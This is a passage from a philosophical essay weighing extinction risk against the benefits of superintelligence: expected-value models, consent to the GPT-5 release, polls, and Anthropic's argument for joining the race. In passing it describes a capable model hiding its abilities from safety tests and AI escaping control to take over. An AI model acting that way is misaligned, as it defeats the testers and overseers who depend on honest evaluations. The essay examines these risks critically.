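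Other readers disputed the outcomes Bostrom considered. Failure might be worse than death, for instance if a few people used AI to dominate everybody else forever. If failure were as bad as 1,000 years of good life are good, the break-even risk in the simple formula would fall from 96% to 48%. Medical research might also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would be a reason to wait longer, and he models a sudden fall in the death rate but doesn't estimate how likely one is.

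People also care about things other than living longer themselves, such as their children growing up and the world continuing after them. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. That is only his guess, but nobody who relies on Bostrom's calculation has shown otherwise. Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, which a surgeon has to get from a patient.

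Bostrom and Jones both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and that people who hold this view should accept less risk.

### Counting future people

Bostrom had once made the best-known argument for putting safety before speed, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated how many people could live in our part of the universe if humanity settled it. Even on his most cautious assumptions, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still put safety first because extinction would lose the whole of the possible future, while a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of it, since galaxies last for billions of years. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction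 by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

That figure leaves out the danger of waiting. If other threats, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, waiting ten years would carry about a 1% risk of extinction from those threats. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this danger against the risk from AI. On this approach, people should keep waiting as long as each year lowers the risk from AI by more than the other threats add.

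If the AI risk is again 20% and falls by 10% a year, and other threats pose a risk of 0.1% a year, the best launch date is about 29 years away, when the AI risk is just under 1%. In Bostrom's 2026 table, the best wait for the same risk and rate of progress is eight months. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

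The two Bostrom papers are consistent. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that people who care only about those who already exist should put more emphasis on speed, because existing people need the technology to arrive before they die. The 2026 paper develops that argument in detail. He planned a companion analysis that would include future generations, but wrote when he posted the paper that the companion "might never get done". Häggström finds this infuriating, because it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste without defending it as his own view.

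Counting future people doesn't automatically favour caution. Jones imagines a world where the same number of people are born every year forever. If AI doubled their lifespans, the total amount of life would double too, so a 50% risk of extinction would leave the expected total unchanged. But this calculation again compares using AI now with never using it. If a century of research could make AI safe, people could wait and lose only one century of longer lives out of an endless future.

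### Counting happy machines

A utilitarian who cares about all conscious beings may have to include AIs. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argued that this makes utilitarians at AI companies dangerous. If AIs can feel pleasure, and can get more of it than people do from the same electricity, then giving everything to the AIs might produce the greatest total happiness. Hendrycks fears that someone who believed this would risk human extinction to achieve it.

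Suppose that a future under human control is worth 1 unit and a universe full of blissful AIs is worth 1,000. If handing over control would certainly end humanity but had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing that universe, this kind of utilitarian should hand it over.

Hendrycks's evidence that people in the industry think this way is fairly weak. He cites the estimates of one Berkeley researcher, Andrew Critch, who thinks about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally superior. Critch estimates that another 5% think AIs will be fitter to survive and that people should accept being replaced. Hendrycks also lists friendships and marriages between people at Anthropic and founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many utilitarians. These ties may explain who gets hired, but they don't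 show what anyone would do to humanity. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but says they could still think the risk worth taking.

Effective altruists replied that their movement is, if anything, obsessed with preventing human extinction. They added that wanting a universe of happy AIs is no reason to build superintelligence carelessly, because an AI that escapes human control will pursue whatever goals it has, and those needn't include anybody's happiness. This is a good reply to a utilitarian who wants to rush, but it is less reassuring about one who thinks the AI's goals are probably good, since in the example above even a 1 in 1,000 chance would be enough to favour building it.

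A better reply is that the example sets the value of human control too low. If AIs turn out to be capable of great happiness, people who are still in charge could decide to create many of them, so a utilitarian can wait and find out. A utilitarian would also give up little by sharing resources with humans. Hendrycks criticises a proposal by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that would give AIs 99.99% of all resources and leave humans 0.01%, calling it a terrarium for humans, and most people would probably agree. But under that proposal, keeping humanity alive would take only one ten-thousandth of the resources, a small sacrifice for anyone with the slightest doubt about utilitarianism.

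Some of Hendrycks's critics also objected that he rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions, which slave owners would have disliked too. Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, in which people give more weight to those they are more closely connected to. One critic said this could excuse racism and nationalism, and that by the theory's own figures a family dog gets about three-quarters of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. But people can share Hendrycks's worry without accepting Eigenism. Most people have never agreed to let AIs replace them, and they could reasonably want to know whether the people building those AIs would consider it.

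### Aaronson's 2% and how it adds up

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI. In it, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of it would mean 160 million expected deaths.

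Many readers took the 2% as Aaronson's estimate of the danger. A few weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that he hadn't meant this, but he also gave about 2% as the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and so favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

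Häggström warns against applying a limit like this to each new model. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude and Gemini. If the risks are independent, the chance that humanity survives 35 such releases is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. Keeping the total risk at 2% would mean limiting the risk from each release to about 1 in 1,700.

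Aaronson can fairly answer that he was describing a single risk taken in exchange for all the answers at once, not a separate risk for each product. The risks may also not be independent. If they all depend on whether one safety method works, a safe release is evidence that the next will be safe too, and the total risk could stay close to 2%. This is less reassuring if each model is much more capable than the last, because a method that controlled the old model may fail on the new one. A company that uses a risk limit therefore needs to say whether it covers one model or the whole programme.

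### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Some of these calculations have the same problem as Pascal's Wager. The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness is worth more than anything people could gain by not believing in God. Someone who accepts this kind of argument can be persuaded to do almost anything by the promise of a large enough reward, even if the reward is very unlikely.

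Häggström feels this difficulty even though he wants AI companies to stop. A one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. But he won't say that this calculation alone is enough to rule out the product. Counting the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future, a number he takes from Bostrom, raises the expected deaths to 10 billion, more than the number of people alive today. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom used the same number to argue that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Häggström has long worried that politicians might take this argument literally.

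Ignoring very small probabilities doesn't work well, because enough of them add up to a large one. Capping how good an outcome can be, as Jones does for wealth, is more promising, but people who do this have to accept that beyond some point even an enormous improvement hardly matters.

None of this is a reason to dismiss the risk from AI, because 10% isn't a tiny probability. Häggström now thinks the argument doesn't need to mention future generations, since a risk that high is bad enough for the people already alive. The distrust applies better to some of the promised benefits. Suppose that W is 40 years and that a successful superintelligence would have only a 1% chance of letting people live for a billion years, and would otherwise add nothing to their lives. The average for B is then about 10 million years and the break-even risk is 99.9996%, so a 1% chance of very long lives would justify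 almost any risk of killing everyone.

It also matters whether anyone can tell if a small effect would raise or lower the risk. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes the case for mathematicians to work on AI safety. If they could lower the extinction risk by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. That is a good reason to try, if they have some idea how. A researcher who hopes to lower the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is more like the person dropping a pencil in Ord and colleagues' example. Her work might just as easily raise the risk, and multiplying the effect by trillions of future people doesn't help her find out which it does.

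## The release of GPT-5: risking lives without consent

Bostrom's heart patient can look at the odds and refuse the operation, but people who face a risk from advanced AI have no such choice, because whoever builds the system decides for everyone. Häggström made this complaint in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, a paper dated 6 August 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.

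### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström asks the reader to imagine sitting in the back of a taxi with two close family members. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the impatient driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would say no, because jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had to decide whether to release GPT-5. Häggström thinks the two decisions are alike because each man, in trying to do people a service, risks a harm many orders of magnitude greater than the good he hopes to do. In Altman's case, the harm would be an AI that took control of the world or killed everyone. Altman knew about this danger. In 2023 he had described the worst outcome of advanced AI as "lights out for all of us", and had signed an open letter about the risk of extinction.

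Häggström also lists three differences:

- The passengers know the chance of a crash, but nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model.
- The taxi holds four people, whereas a rogue AI could kill 8 billion. The good that GPT-5 might do is also far greater than five saved minutes.
- The driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman asked "very few or perhaps none" of the people he might be endangering.

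He thinks all three give Altman more reason than the driver to hold back. In *With great power comes great responsibility* (2025), a blog post introducing the paper, he calls the AI companies' behaviour "a unilateral moral trespass against humanity". He is clearly right that failing to ask for consent makes Altman's case worse. The difference in scale is harder to judge, because both the harm and the benefit are larger. Bostrom would answer that superintelligence is a much better bet than the jump, because it might save billions of lives as well as end them.

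The taxi case doesn't show that consent matters, because someone who reasons by expected value would refuse to jump without asking anybody. If each of the four people has 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death is an expected loss of 1.6 years of life in total, and jumping saves 20 minutes between them.

Consent matters even when the bet is good. Suppose the passengers are all dying, and they can reach the hospital in time for a cure only if the taxi jumps. Most would tell the driver to go. He should still ask, because they're sitting right behind him and the lives are theirs. If he jumps without asking, they can be glad he did it and still object that the decision wasn't his to make.

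### Whether the safe release of GPT-5 matters

GPT-5 didn't take control of the world or kill everyone. That doesn't make the release right, just as a safe landing wouldn't make it right to jump the bridge. But the outcome is some evidence about how dangerous the release was.

The safe release of GPT-5 isn't much evidence that releasing it carried no risk. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that the release carried a 1% risk and that it carried none. After the safe release, they should lower the probability of a 1% risk from 50% to 49.7%. Fifty such releases without a disaster would lower it only to about 38%. Anyone who had been 90% sure that GPT-5 would kill everyone should change their mind much more. Häggström never gave a figure for GPT-5, but he put current risk levels well into double digits, apparently meaning AI development as a whole.

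He had also argued beforehand that a lack of disasters proves little, because no model had yet been capable enough to seriously challenge the companies' safety tests. He doubts that the tests will work on a model that is. Testers can't try every situation a model will meet, and a clever enough model might hide what it can do. Staff also have to run a model to test it, so the danger may begin before release. If so, asking the public for permission on the day of release would be too late.

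A defender of OpenAI can fairly say that GPT-5 was too weak to take over the world and that the company had good reason to think so. On that view, the release was more like an ordinary drive than a jump, and the argument applies only to some later, more capable model. Häggström replies that nobody knows in advance which model that will be, so developers should assume it is the next one.

### Whether people who drive can object

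Ordinary drivers also endanger other people without asking permission. Nozick's problem is that if every chance of violating someone's rights is forbidden, then so is almost everything people do. The blogger Nicholas Decker uses this problem against critics of AI in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He points out that drivers may run someone over and that people who stop to talk may pass on the flu, and concludes that someone with a deontological theory would find it hard to oppose advanced AI "without hypocrisy".

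Nozick's problem doesn't rule out a right against large risks. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and the country has roughly 240 million licensed drivers. Even if none of the victims were the driver at fault, the average driver would kill one person about every 6,000 years. A person can accept that risk and object to a 5% chance of killing everybody without hypocrisy.

Driving also comes with many of the safeguards that AI's critics are asking for. Drivers need a licence and usually insurance, and they must obey speed limits set by public authorities that voters can influence. A driver who ignored the limits because he thought his journey was especially valuable would lose his licence.

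Decker's second argument is that anyone who debates the numbers has already accepted consequentialism, the view that only results matter. But a speed limit is a number, and a driver who breaks it can't excuse himself by showing that the trip did more good than harm. A deontologist can use probabilities in the same way, to specify which risks a duty forbids. She still has to explain why the limit should be set where it is, and Decker is right that this is hard.

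He also argues that extinction only changes the timing of deaths that were going to happen anyway. The same is true of murder, where nobody accepts it as a defence.

### Hansson's fair exchange

Suppose a company can build a system that has a 5% chance of killing everyone. Otherwise, everyone lives another 1,000 healthy years, instead of the 40 they would have without it. This example leaves out, for now, rival companies and the option of waiting. Building the system gives each person an expected 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 years, so by expected value the company should build it.

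In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson develops a rule for when one person may expose another to danger. He first considers allowing it whenever the benefit outweighs the risk, but this would let a company endanger one person to enrich another. He then tries requiring the benefit to go to the person in danger, but this would rule out all traffic, so he allows people to exchange risks, as drivers do.

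These trades can be indirect. A woman who lives beside a factory might never buy its product, but she might buy something from a distant factory whose fumes other people breathe. But a rule that required only some advantage for everyone would let an upper class leave all the dangerous jobs to a lower class, as long as the lower class was slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's final rule therefore lets people endanger someone only within a fair system of shared risks and benefits that leaves that person better off.

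If everyone gets the extra years, the company might pass this test. If only the richest tenth of people get them, everyone else has a 5% chance of losing 40 years and nothing to gain, so their expected remaining life falls from 40 years to 38. The overall average still rises to about 129 years. The project would be justified under an expected-value calculation that only adds up years, but Hansson would reject it because nine people in ten would be taking a risk for the benefit of the richest tenth. GPT-5 raises the same issue on a smaller scale, because about two billion people don't use the internet and would share any risk from it without being able to use it.

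Even when everyone gets the extra years, someone has to decide what counts as a person's advantage. A grandmother may be content with another ten years and care mostly that her grandchildren grow up. She gains enormously from the gamble if advantage is measured in years, but she thinks she loses. Hansson wants to treat each person as "a sovereign individual", which suggests that she should be the judge. But if everyone's judgment is final, his rule gives each person something close to a veto, which he thinks would make society unworkable.

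### Contractualism: justifying the risk to each person

Contractualists hold that people should act only in ways they could justify to each person affected, so they compare individuals' claims instead of adding them up. They disagree about whether to compare people's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out (ex ante) or the complaints of those who end up losing (ex post).

In an example of Hansson's, gas is leaking in a factory. The managers can send in a repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Releasing it would kill ten people on average, so expected value favours sending the repairman. The ex ante test favours releasing the gas, because the repairman's much higher risk gives him a stronger claim than any neighbour has. On the ex post test, his claim is no stronger than that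 of a neighbour who would be killed, because each would lose as much as he would.

In the AI example, the ex ante test permits building because everybody's prospects improve from 40 years to 950. It may even permit building when only the richest tenth benefit. Each of them expects to gain 910 years and everyone else expects to lose two years, so a rich person has the strongest individual claim. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Korbinian Rüger argues more generally that the ex ante test has consequences most contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should use the ex post test instead.

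The ex post test can be too strict. A new motorway will almost certainly kill somebody, and that person's complaint against building it is much stronger than the complaint of a driver who would arrive half an hour later without it. In *The Luckless and the Doomed*, Sune Holm defends the ex post approach but accepts that it seems to forbid many useful activities that most people consider permissible.

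If the AI system fails, each person who dies loses 40 years, and on the ex post test the company can't excuse itself by saying the odds were good. But if the company holds back and the system would have worked, each person loses 960 years. The ex post test therefore forbids building only if being killed gives someone a stronger complaint than not having their life extended. Most deontologists believe that it does. People who run a risky but useful business can usually compensate its victims, but extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

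Decker relies instead on hypothetical agreement, since he believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Philosophers have long tried to work out what people would agree to if nobody knew their place in society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, John Rawls thought they would choose the society whose worst position was least bad, while John Harsanyi thought they would maximise expected value. People who reasoned as Harsanyi expected would probably take the 5% gamble, but those who reasoned as Rawls expected might well refuse it. So this approach doesn't show that everyone would accept the gamble unless everyone already agrees on how to treat risk.

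### Enough good to override the duty

On a threshold view, the duty not to endanger people gives way when enough good is at stake. D'Alessandro describes a closely related position, moderate deontology, which holds that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them, but not infinitely stronger.

In the example, each person's expected loss is 2 years (5% of 40) and expected gain is 912 years (95% of 960). The gain is 456 times the loss, so even someone who counted harms 100 times as heavily as benefits would let the company build the system. If the system added only 20 years to each life, the expected gain would be 19 years, and someone who counted harms ten times as heavily would forbid building it. A threshold view therefore has the same weakness as expected-value reasoning, because a developer can overcome the duty by promising a large enough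 benefit.

A threshold deontologist can resist this by pointing out that in the usual examples, breaking the duty is the only way to save thousands of people. That justification doesn't apply if the company could wait a few years and provide most of the benefit at a much lower risk. She can also limit how much risk any benefit can justify. D'Alessandro quotes the philosopher Mitchell Barrington, who thinks a good theory should forbid acts that are likely enough to violate a duty, whatever the benefits, but let benefits justify smaller risks.

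D'Alessandro warns that any such limit will be arbitrary. That's true, but lawmakers often choose somewhat arbitrary numbers, including voting ages and the tolerable-risk limits for nuclear plants. People can disagree about whether the acceptable risk of killing everyone should be one in a million or one in a billion and still agree that 5% is too high.

### Asking 8 billion people

Before an operation, a doctor has to explain the risks and the patient can say no. Häggström doesn't think this kind of consent can work for a project that affects the whole world. If everyone had a veto and only one person in a million used it, 8,000 people would refuse. Such a veto would also have stopped most of the technology that made people richer. But he reports that Hansson thinks it is wrong to call it informed consent if people have no veto, because they can't opt out.

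More than two billion of the people at risk are children, who can't consent for themselves. A doctor can usually tell a patient how often an operation goes wrong, whereas AI developers don't know how likely their systems are to cause a catastrophe. People also can't avoid the risk of extinction by refusing consent, as a patient can avoid the risks of an operation by refusing it.

Häggström concludes that AI companies need collective consent, given democratically. He thinks they would need it even if nothing went wrong, because success would transform work and the rest of society. He asks for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025, he thought no such election had taken place.

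Elections are an imprecise way to find out whether people consent to the risk from AI. Voters choose between candidates who disagree about taxes, crime and a dozen other things, so it is hard to infer their views on AI from who wins. Americans are also only about 4% of the people who would share the risk from an American company.

Legislation can be more specific. A woman who lives near a nuclear plant never signed a consent form, but her representatives wrote the law that lets a regulator refuse the plant a licence, and she can campaign to change that law. An AI law could work the same way, although companies will lobby the people who write it, and it would apply to other countries only if they agreed to a treaty.

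In a citizens' assembly, people chosen at random study a question, hear from experts on different sides and make recommendations. Ireland used one to consider its ban on abortion. The 99 members recommended changing the law, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum in 2018. An assembly of 1,000 people chosen at random from the whole world would include about 180 Indians, 170 Chinese and 40 Americans. It would be better informed than an electorate and more representative than any national parliament, but it could not make companies follow its recommendations.

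All of these would still let a majority expose a minority to a risk that it had voted against. That would be very unfair if the majority were safe, as when townspeople vote to build a dam above other people's farms. With extinction, the majority would face the same danger as everyone else, which makes its vote more legitimate. But for a risk this serious and irreversible, it seems reasonable to require more than 51% of the vote, as many countries do for changes to their constitutions.

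Someone who reasons by expected value may object that votes and assemblies delay the technology, and that people die waiting for it. But developers could use the delay for safety research. In the earlier example with a 20% risk, a year's delay was worthwhile if it cut the risk by about half a percentage point.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers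 and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complains that companies are going ahead without "broad public consent".

The Statement treats safety and consent as separate requirements, so either scientists or the public could hold up superintelligence. Even if scientists agreed it was safe, the public could refuse it because they didn't want to live in the world it would create. But the signatories don't say how broad the scientific consensus must be, which countries' publics count or who decides when the ban ends. Their proposal also wouldn't have stopped GPT-5, which wasn't a superintelligence.

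The institute published a poll of Americans with the Statement. According to a comment on plex's (2025) forum post, *Statement on Superintelligence*, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. Campaigners chose those words, and few people would support something described as "unregulated".

### What polls can show about consent

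Polls by other organisations also find that Americans are worried about AI. In October 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In a September poll covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of that happening. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, think the government has done too little to regulate AI.

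Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked more detailed questions in September:

| Americans' answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% |
| Companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% |
| Companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety | 30% |
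| Companies should slow down | 47% |

Only 30% chose stopping in the Quinnipiac poll, although 64% in the earlier poll had opposed developing superhuman AI before it is proven safe. The questions covered different systems, and Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

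Roser used only surveys of randomly chosen people, because polls that anyone can sign up for can be badly wrong. In one such poll, a fifth of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked a randomly chosen panel.

Even a well-run poll is a poor substitute for consent. Someone can be very concerned about an operation and still agree to it. None of the poll questions described here offered people a trade like the one in the example, a stated chance of extinction in exchange for centuries of healthy life. People also answer polls in a few minutes, and nothing depends on their answers.

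The polls also cover only a small part of the world. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup study that found more fear of the future in wealthy countries with many daily AI users. People in poorer countries might be more willing to take the risk because they have more to gain. They might also refuse if they expected richer countries to get most of the benefits.

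Using an AI company's products does not necessarily show consent to the risks it takes, though the company might argue that it does. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day, yet majorities say AI is advancing too quickly. Someone can think this and still use a chatbot, since one person who stops loses a useful tool and does almost nothing to reduce the danger.

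The limits of these polls are a bigger problem for the companies than for their critics. A surgeon can't treat a patient's unclear answer as consent. Likewise, a developer who needs the public's permission can't claim it from polls in which 77% of respondents want the industry to slow down or stop.

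## Anthropic: building AI because others will

AI companies can't show that the public has accepted the risk from superintelligence, but some of their leaders think the public would face that risk anyway. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, has long argued that powerful AI will be built with or without it, so developers who care about safety should be among those leading its development. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company could "reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world where it didn't exist.

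Anthropic's case for building AI is a replacement argument, the claim that one may build a dangerous thing because someone less careful would otherwise build it. The careful contractor used the same kind of argument to justify building a bad dam, on the grounds that someone else would build a worse one. Whether the argument can excuse Anthropic depends on some arithmetic as well as moral judgment.

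### When joining the race lowers the risk

Suppose there is a probability p that other companies build superintelligence if Anthropic stays out, and a probability R that their system kills everyone. The extinction risk without Anthropic is then p × R. If Anthropic builds the system instead, with a risk of A, and its entry speeds up the race and so adds a further risk s, joining lowers the total risk if

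A + s < p × R

If p is 90%, R is 20%, A is 10% and s is 3 percentage points, the risk is 13% with Anthropic and 18% without it, so Anthropic should join. If p were 60%, the risk without Anthropic would be 12%, so it should stay out.

This version overstates the case for Anthropic because it assumes that Anthropic's system replaces everyone else's. Suppose Anthropic has only a 1 in 3 chance of finishing first, and whoever finishes first determines the outcome. The risk with Anthropic in the race is then (1/3 × 10%) + (2/3 × 20%) + 3%, or 19.7%, barely below the 20% risk without it.

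Amodei would answer that Anthropic doesn't have to win. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety methods and compete with it for staff who care about them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He finds that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If Anthropic's example cut its rivals' risk from 20% to 17%, the total risk would be 17.7%, slightly lower than the 18% without Anthropic.

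Let f be Anthropic's chance of getting there first, and d the amount by which its example lowers its rivals' risk. Joining lowers the total risk when

f(R − A) + (1 − f)d > s + (1 − p)R

The left side is the good Anthropic does, either by winning or by making the winner more careful. The right side is the harm it does by speeding up the race and by starting one in cases where nobody else would have built the system. In the example, the left side is 5.3 points and the right side is 5. The answer flips if any one input moves past the value in the last column:

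| Input | Assumed value | Joining raises the risk if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that others build it anyway | 90% | Below 88% |
| Rivals' risk | 20% | Below 18.6% |
| Anthropic's risk | 10% | Above 11% |
| Anthropic's chance of getting there first | 33% | Below 29% |
| Fall in rivals' risk because of Anthropic's example | 3 points | Below 2.5 points |
| Risk added by a faster race | 3 points | Above 3.3 points |

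These inputs are invented, and deliberately close to the point where joining makes no difference to the total risk. If the rivals' risk were 50%, joining would lower the total from 45% to about 38%, and small changes to the inputs would not reverse that. So the argument is good if Anthropic's rivals are reckless, but poor if all the leading companies are about equally dangerous.

The calculation also treats p as fixed, but Anthropic's own decisions affect it. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". In 2021 it was much less certain that others would build superintelligence soon, and Anthropic's success has probably helped make that prediction come true.

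### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he studied the risk that AI destroys humanity. In November 2025 he published an essay explaining why he was leaving to help Anthropic design the character of Claude, its AI model. He judged the company net positive in expectation. AI companies are well placed to study the most capable models for signs of danger, share what they find and push for regulation, and he thought Anthropic unusually likely to do so. He believed these benefits outweighed its part in speeding up the AI race, though he was less sure than he wanted to be.

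Carlsmith felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He warned in a note that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, which could easily matter. In the example, if the same people working for governments and nonprofits would have cut the rivals' risk from 20% to 19%, the risk without Anthropic falls to 17.1%, and joining is a mistake again.

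He also doubts that deciding whether Anthropic is good or bad overall would settle whether he should work there. A new employee mostly strengthens whatever the company is already doing, but someone in a particular job can counteract it. He thinks some safety researchers do good inside companies that probably do harm overall.

A deontologist will ask whether such work is permissible even if it does good. Carlsmith raises this question in a note but doesn't try to settle it. He reports a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies are acting rightly, and says that if the intuition is reliable, a company's overall harm isn't enough to rule out working there. This won't persuade anyone who doesn't share the intuition, which may also be biased, since people tend to judge their friends kindly.

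In the second half of the essay, Carlsmith says he doesn't think anyone should be building superintelligence yet. He puts the chance that it destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic could be the cause. He believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan for making superintelligence safe, and the work made him more pessimistic. He sums up the plan as either getting lucky or having weaker AIs solve the problem in a hurry, in a field where researchers can't learn from a fatal mistake.

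An Anthropic employee who has thought about this question for years doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence justify the risk of building it. He thinks this probably holds even for purely selfish people, who would do better to wait a few years for safer systems. This leaves him with only one viable justification for building it, the replacement argument that someone else would do so anyway.

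Carlsmith believes a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't let any company do this work, but he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down unilaterally in this one. He does think a time may come when it should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

### George and the keener chemist

Häggström's rule is that someone whose project might kill everyone should back off, whatever a neighbour is building. A 1973 example from the philosopher Bernard Williams helps explain why a person might accept such a rule. George is a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and wants to refuse. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will otherwise go to a keener man who will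 speed up the research.

If only results matter, George should obviously take the job. Williams thought George would be right to refuse. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, not for what other people do. If George had to take the job whenever a worse man was available, other people's plans would decide how he spent his life, and his own convictions would count for very little.

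George has a better case for taking the job than Anthropic has for building AI. He would do good by being a slow, reluctant weapons researcher, but Anthropic can't help that way because it needs models close to the best, and Amodei thinks its example has the most influence when it leads. If George could influence other laboratories only by inventing a deadlier nerve gas than theirs, his colleague's argument for taking the job would sound much worse.

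Williams thought that results can sometimes override a person's convictions. In his companion example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot. If Jim shoots one of them, the captain will let the other nineteen go. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. A defender of Anthropic could say that its case is more like Jim's, because the risk of extinction puts so many lives at stake.

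But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, since the villagers are already lined up against a wall, and they are begging him to accept. Anthropic is relying on a forecast about its rivals, and most of the people it hopes to save want the industry to slow down.

### What a careful developer's withdrawal would change

Critics who urge Anthropic to withdraw need to consider the consequences. If the leading company is four months ahead, its withdrawal delays superintelligence by about four months before a rival that poses a higher risk builds it. The world also loses any safety research the company was doing on its best models. Rotblat was right by his own standards to leave Los Alamos, but his departure didn't stop the development of the bomb.

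A withdrawal might do more good than this if it slowed the rivals too. Some of them are racing partly because Anthropic is, and governments might take a warning more seriously from a company that had given up its business to make it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, doubts this. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk from its models is low but can't convince anyone that it's high. He expects that most people would think a company that paused in that zone was raising a false alarm.

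He has a good example. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections against people using its models to make biological or chemical weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after research that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. But the same example supports putting the burden of proof on the developer. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers couldn't show that the risk was low or that it was high either, and they were right to recommend a delay.

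### If every developer reasons alike

Every developer can make the replacement argument at the same time. Suppose five companies care only about lowering the extinction risk. If all five build superintelligence, the risk is 20%. If one careful company drops out and the other four continue, it rises to 21%. Each company is then right to think that quitting alone would make things worse. But if all five stopped, the risk would be zero, so sound reasoning by each company leads to a 20% risk of extinction that they could have avoided together.

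A company that builds superintelligence only because others will has no reason to break an agreement to stop, as long as it is sure the others will keep it. Building alone would only bring back the risk that the others had removed. Real companies also want money and prestige, which gives them a reason to cheat. Eagerness to join an agreement that everyone can check is therefore a fair test of anyone who uses the replacement argument. If they would keep building after their rivals had stopped, they were building for some other reason.

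Some decision theorists would go further and tell each company to stop even without an agreement. They argue that people who reason alike will probably decide alike, so each person is in effect choosing for all of them. Carlsmith discusses this in a note and thinks it doesn't apply well to the AI race. Some developers have made clear that they would continue whatever anyone else did. Their decisions don't depend on reasoning like Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't expect that if it holds back, they will too.

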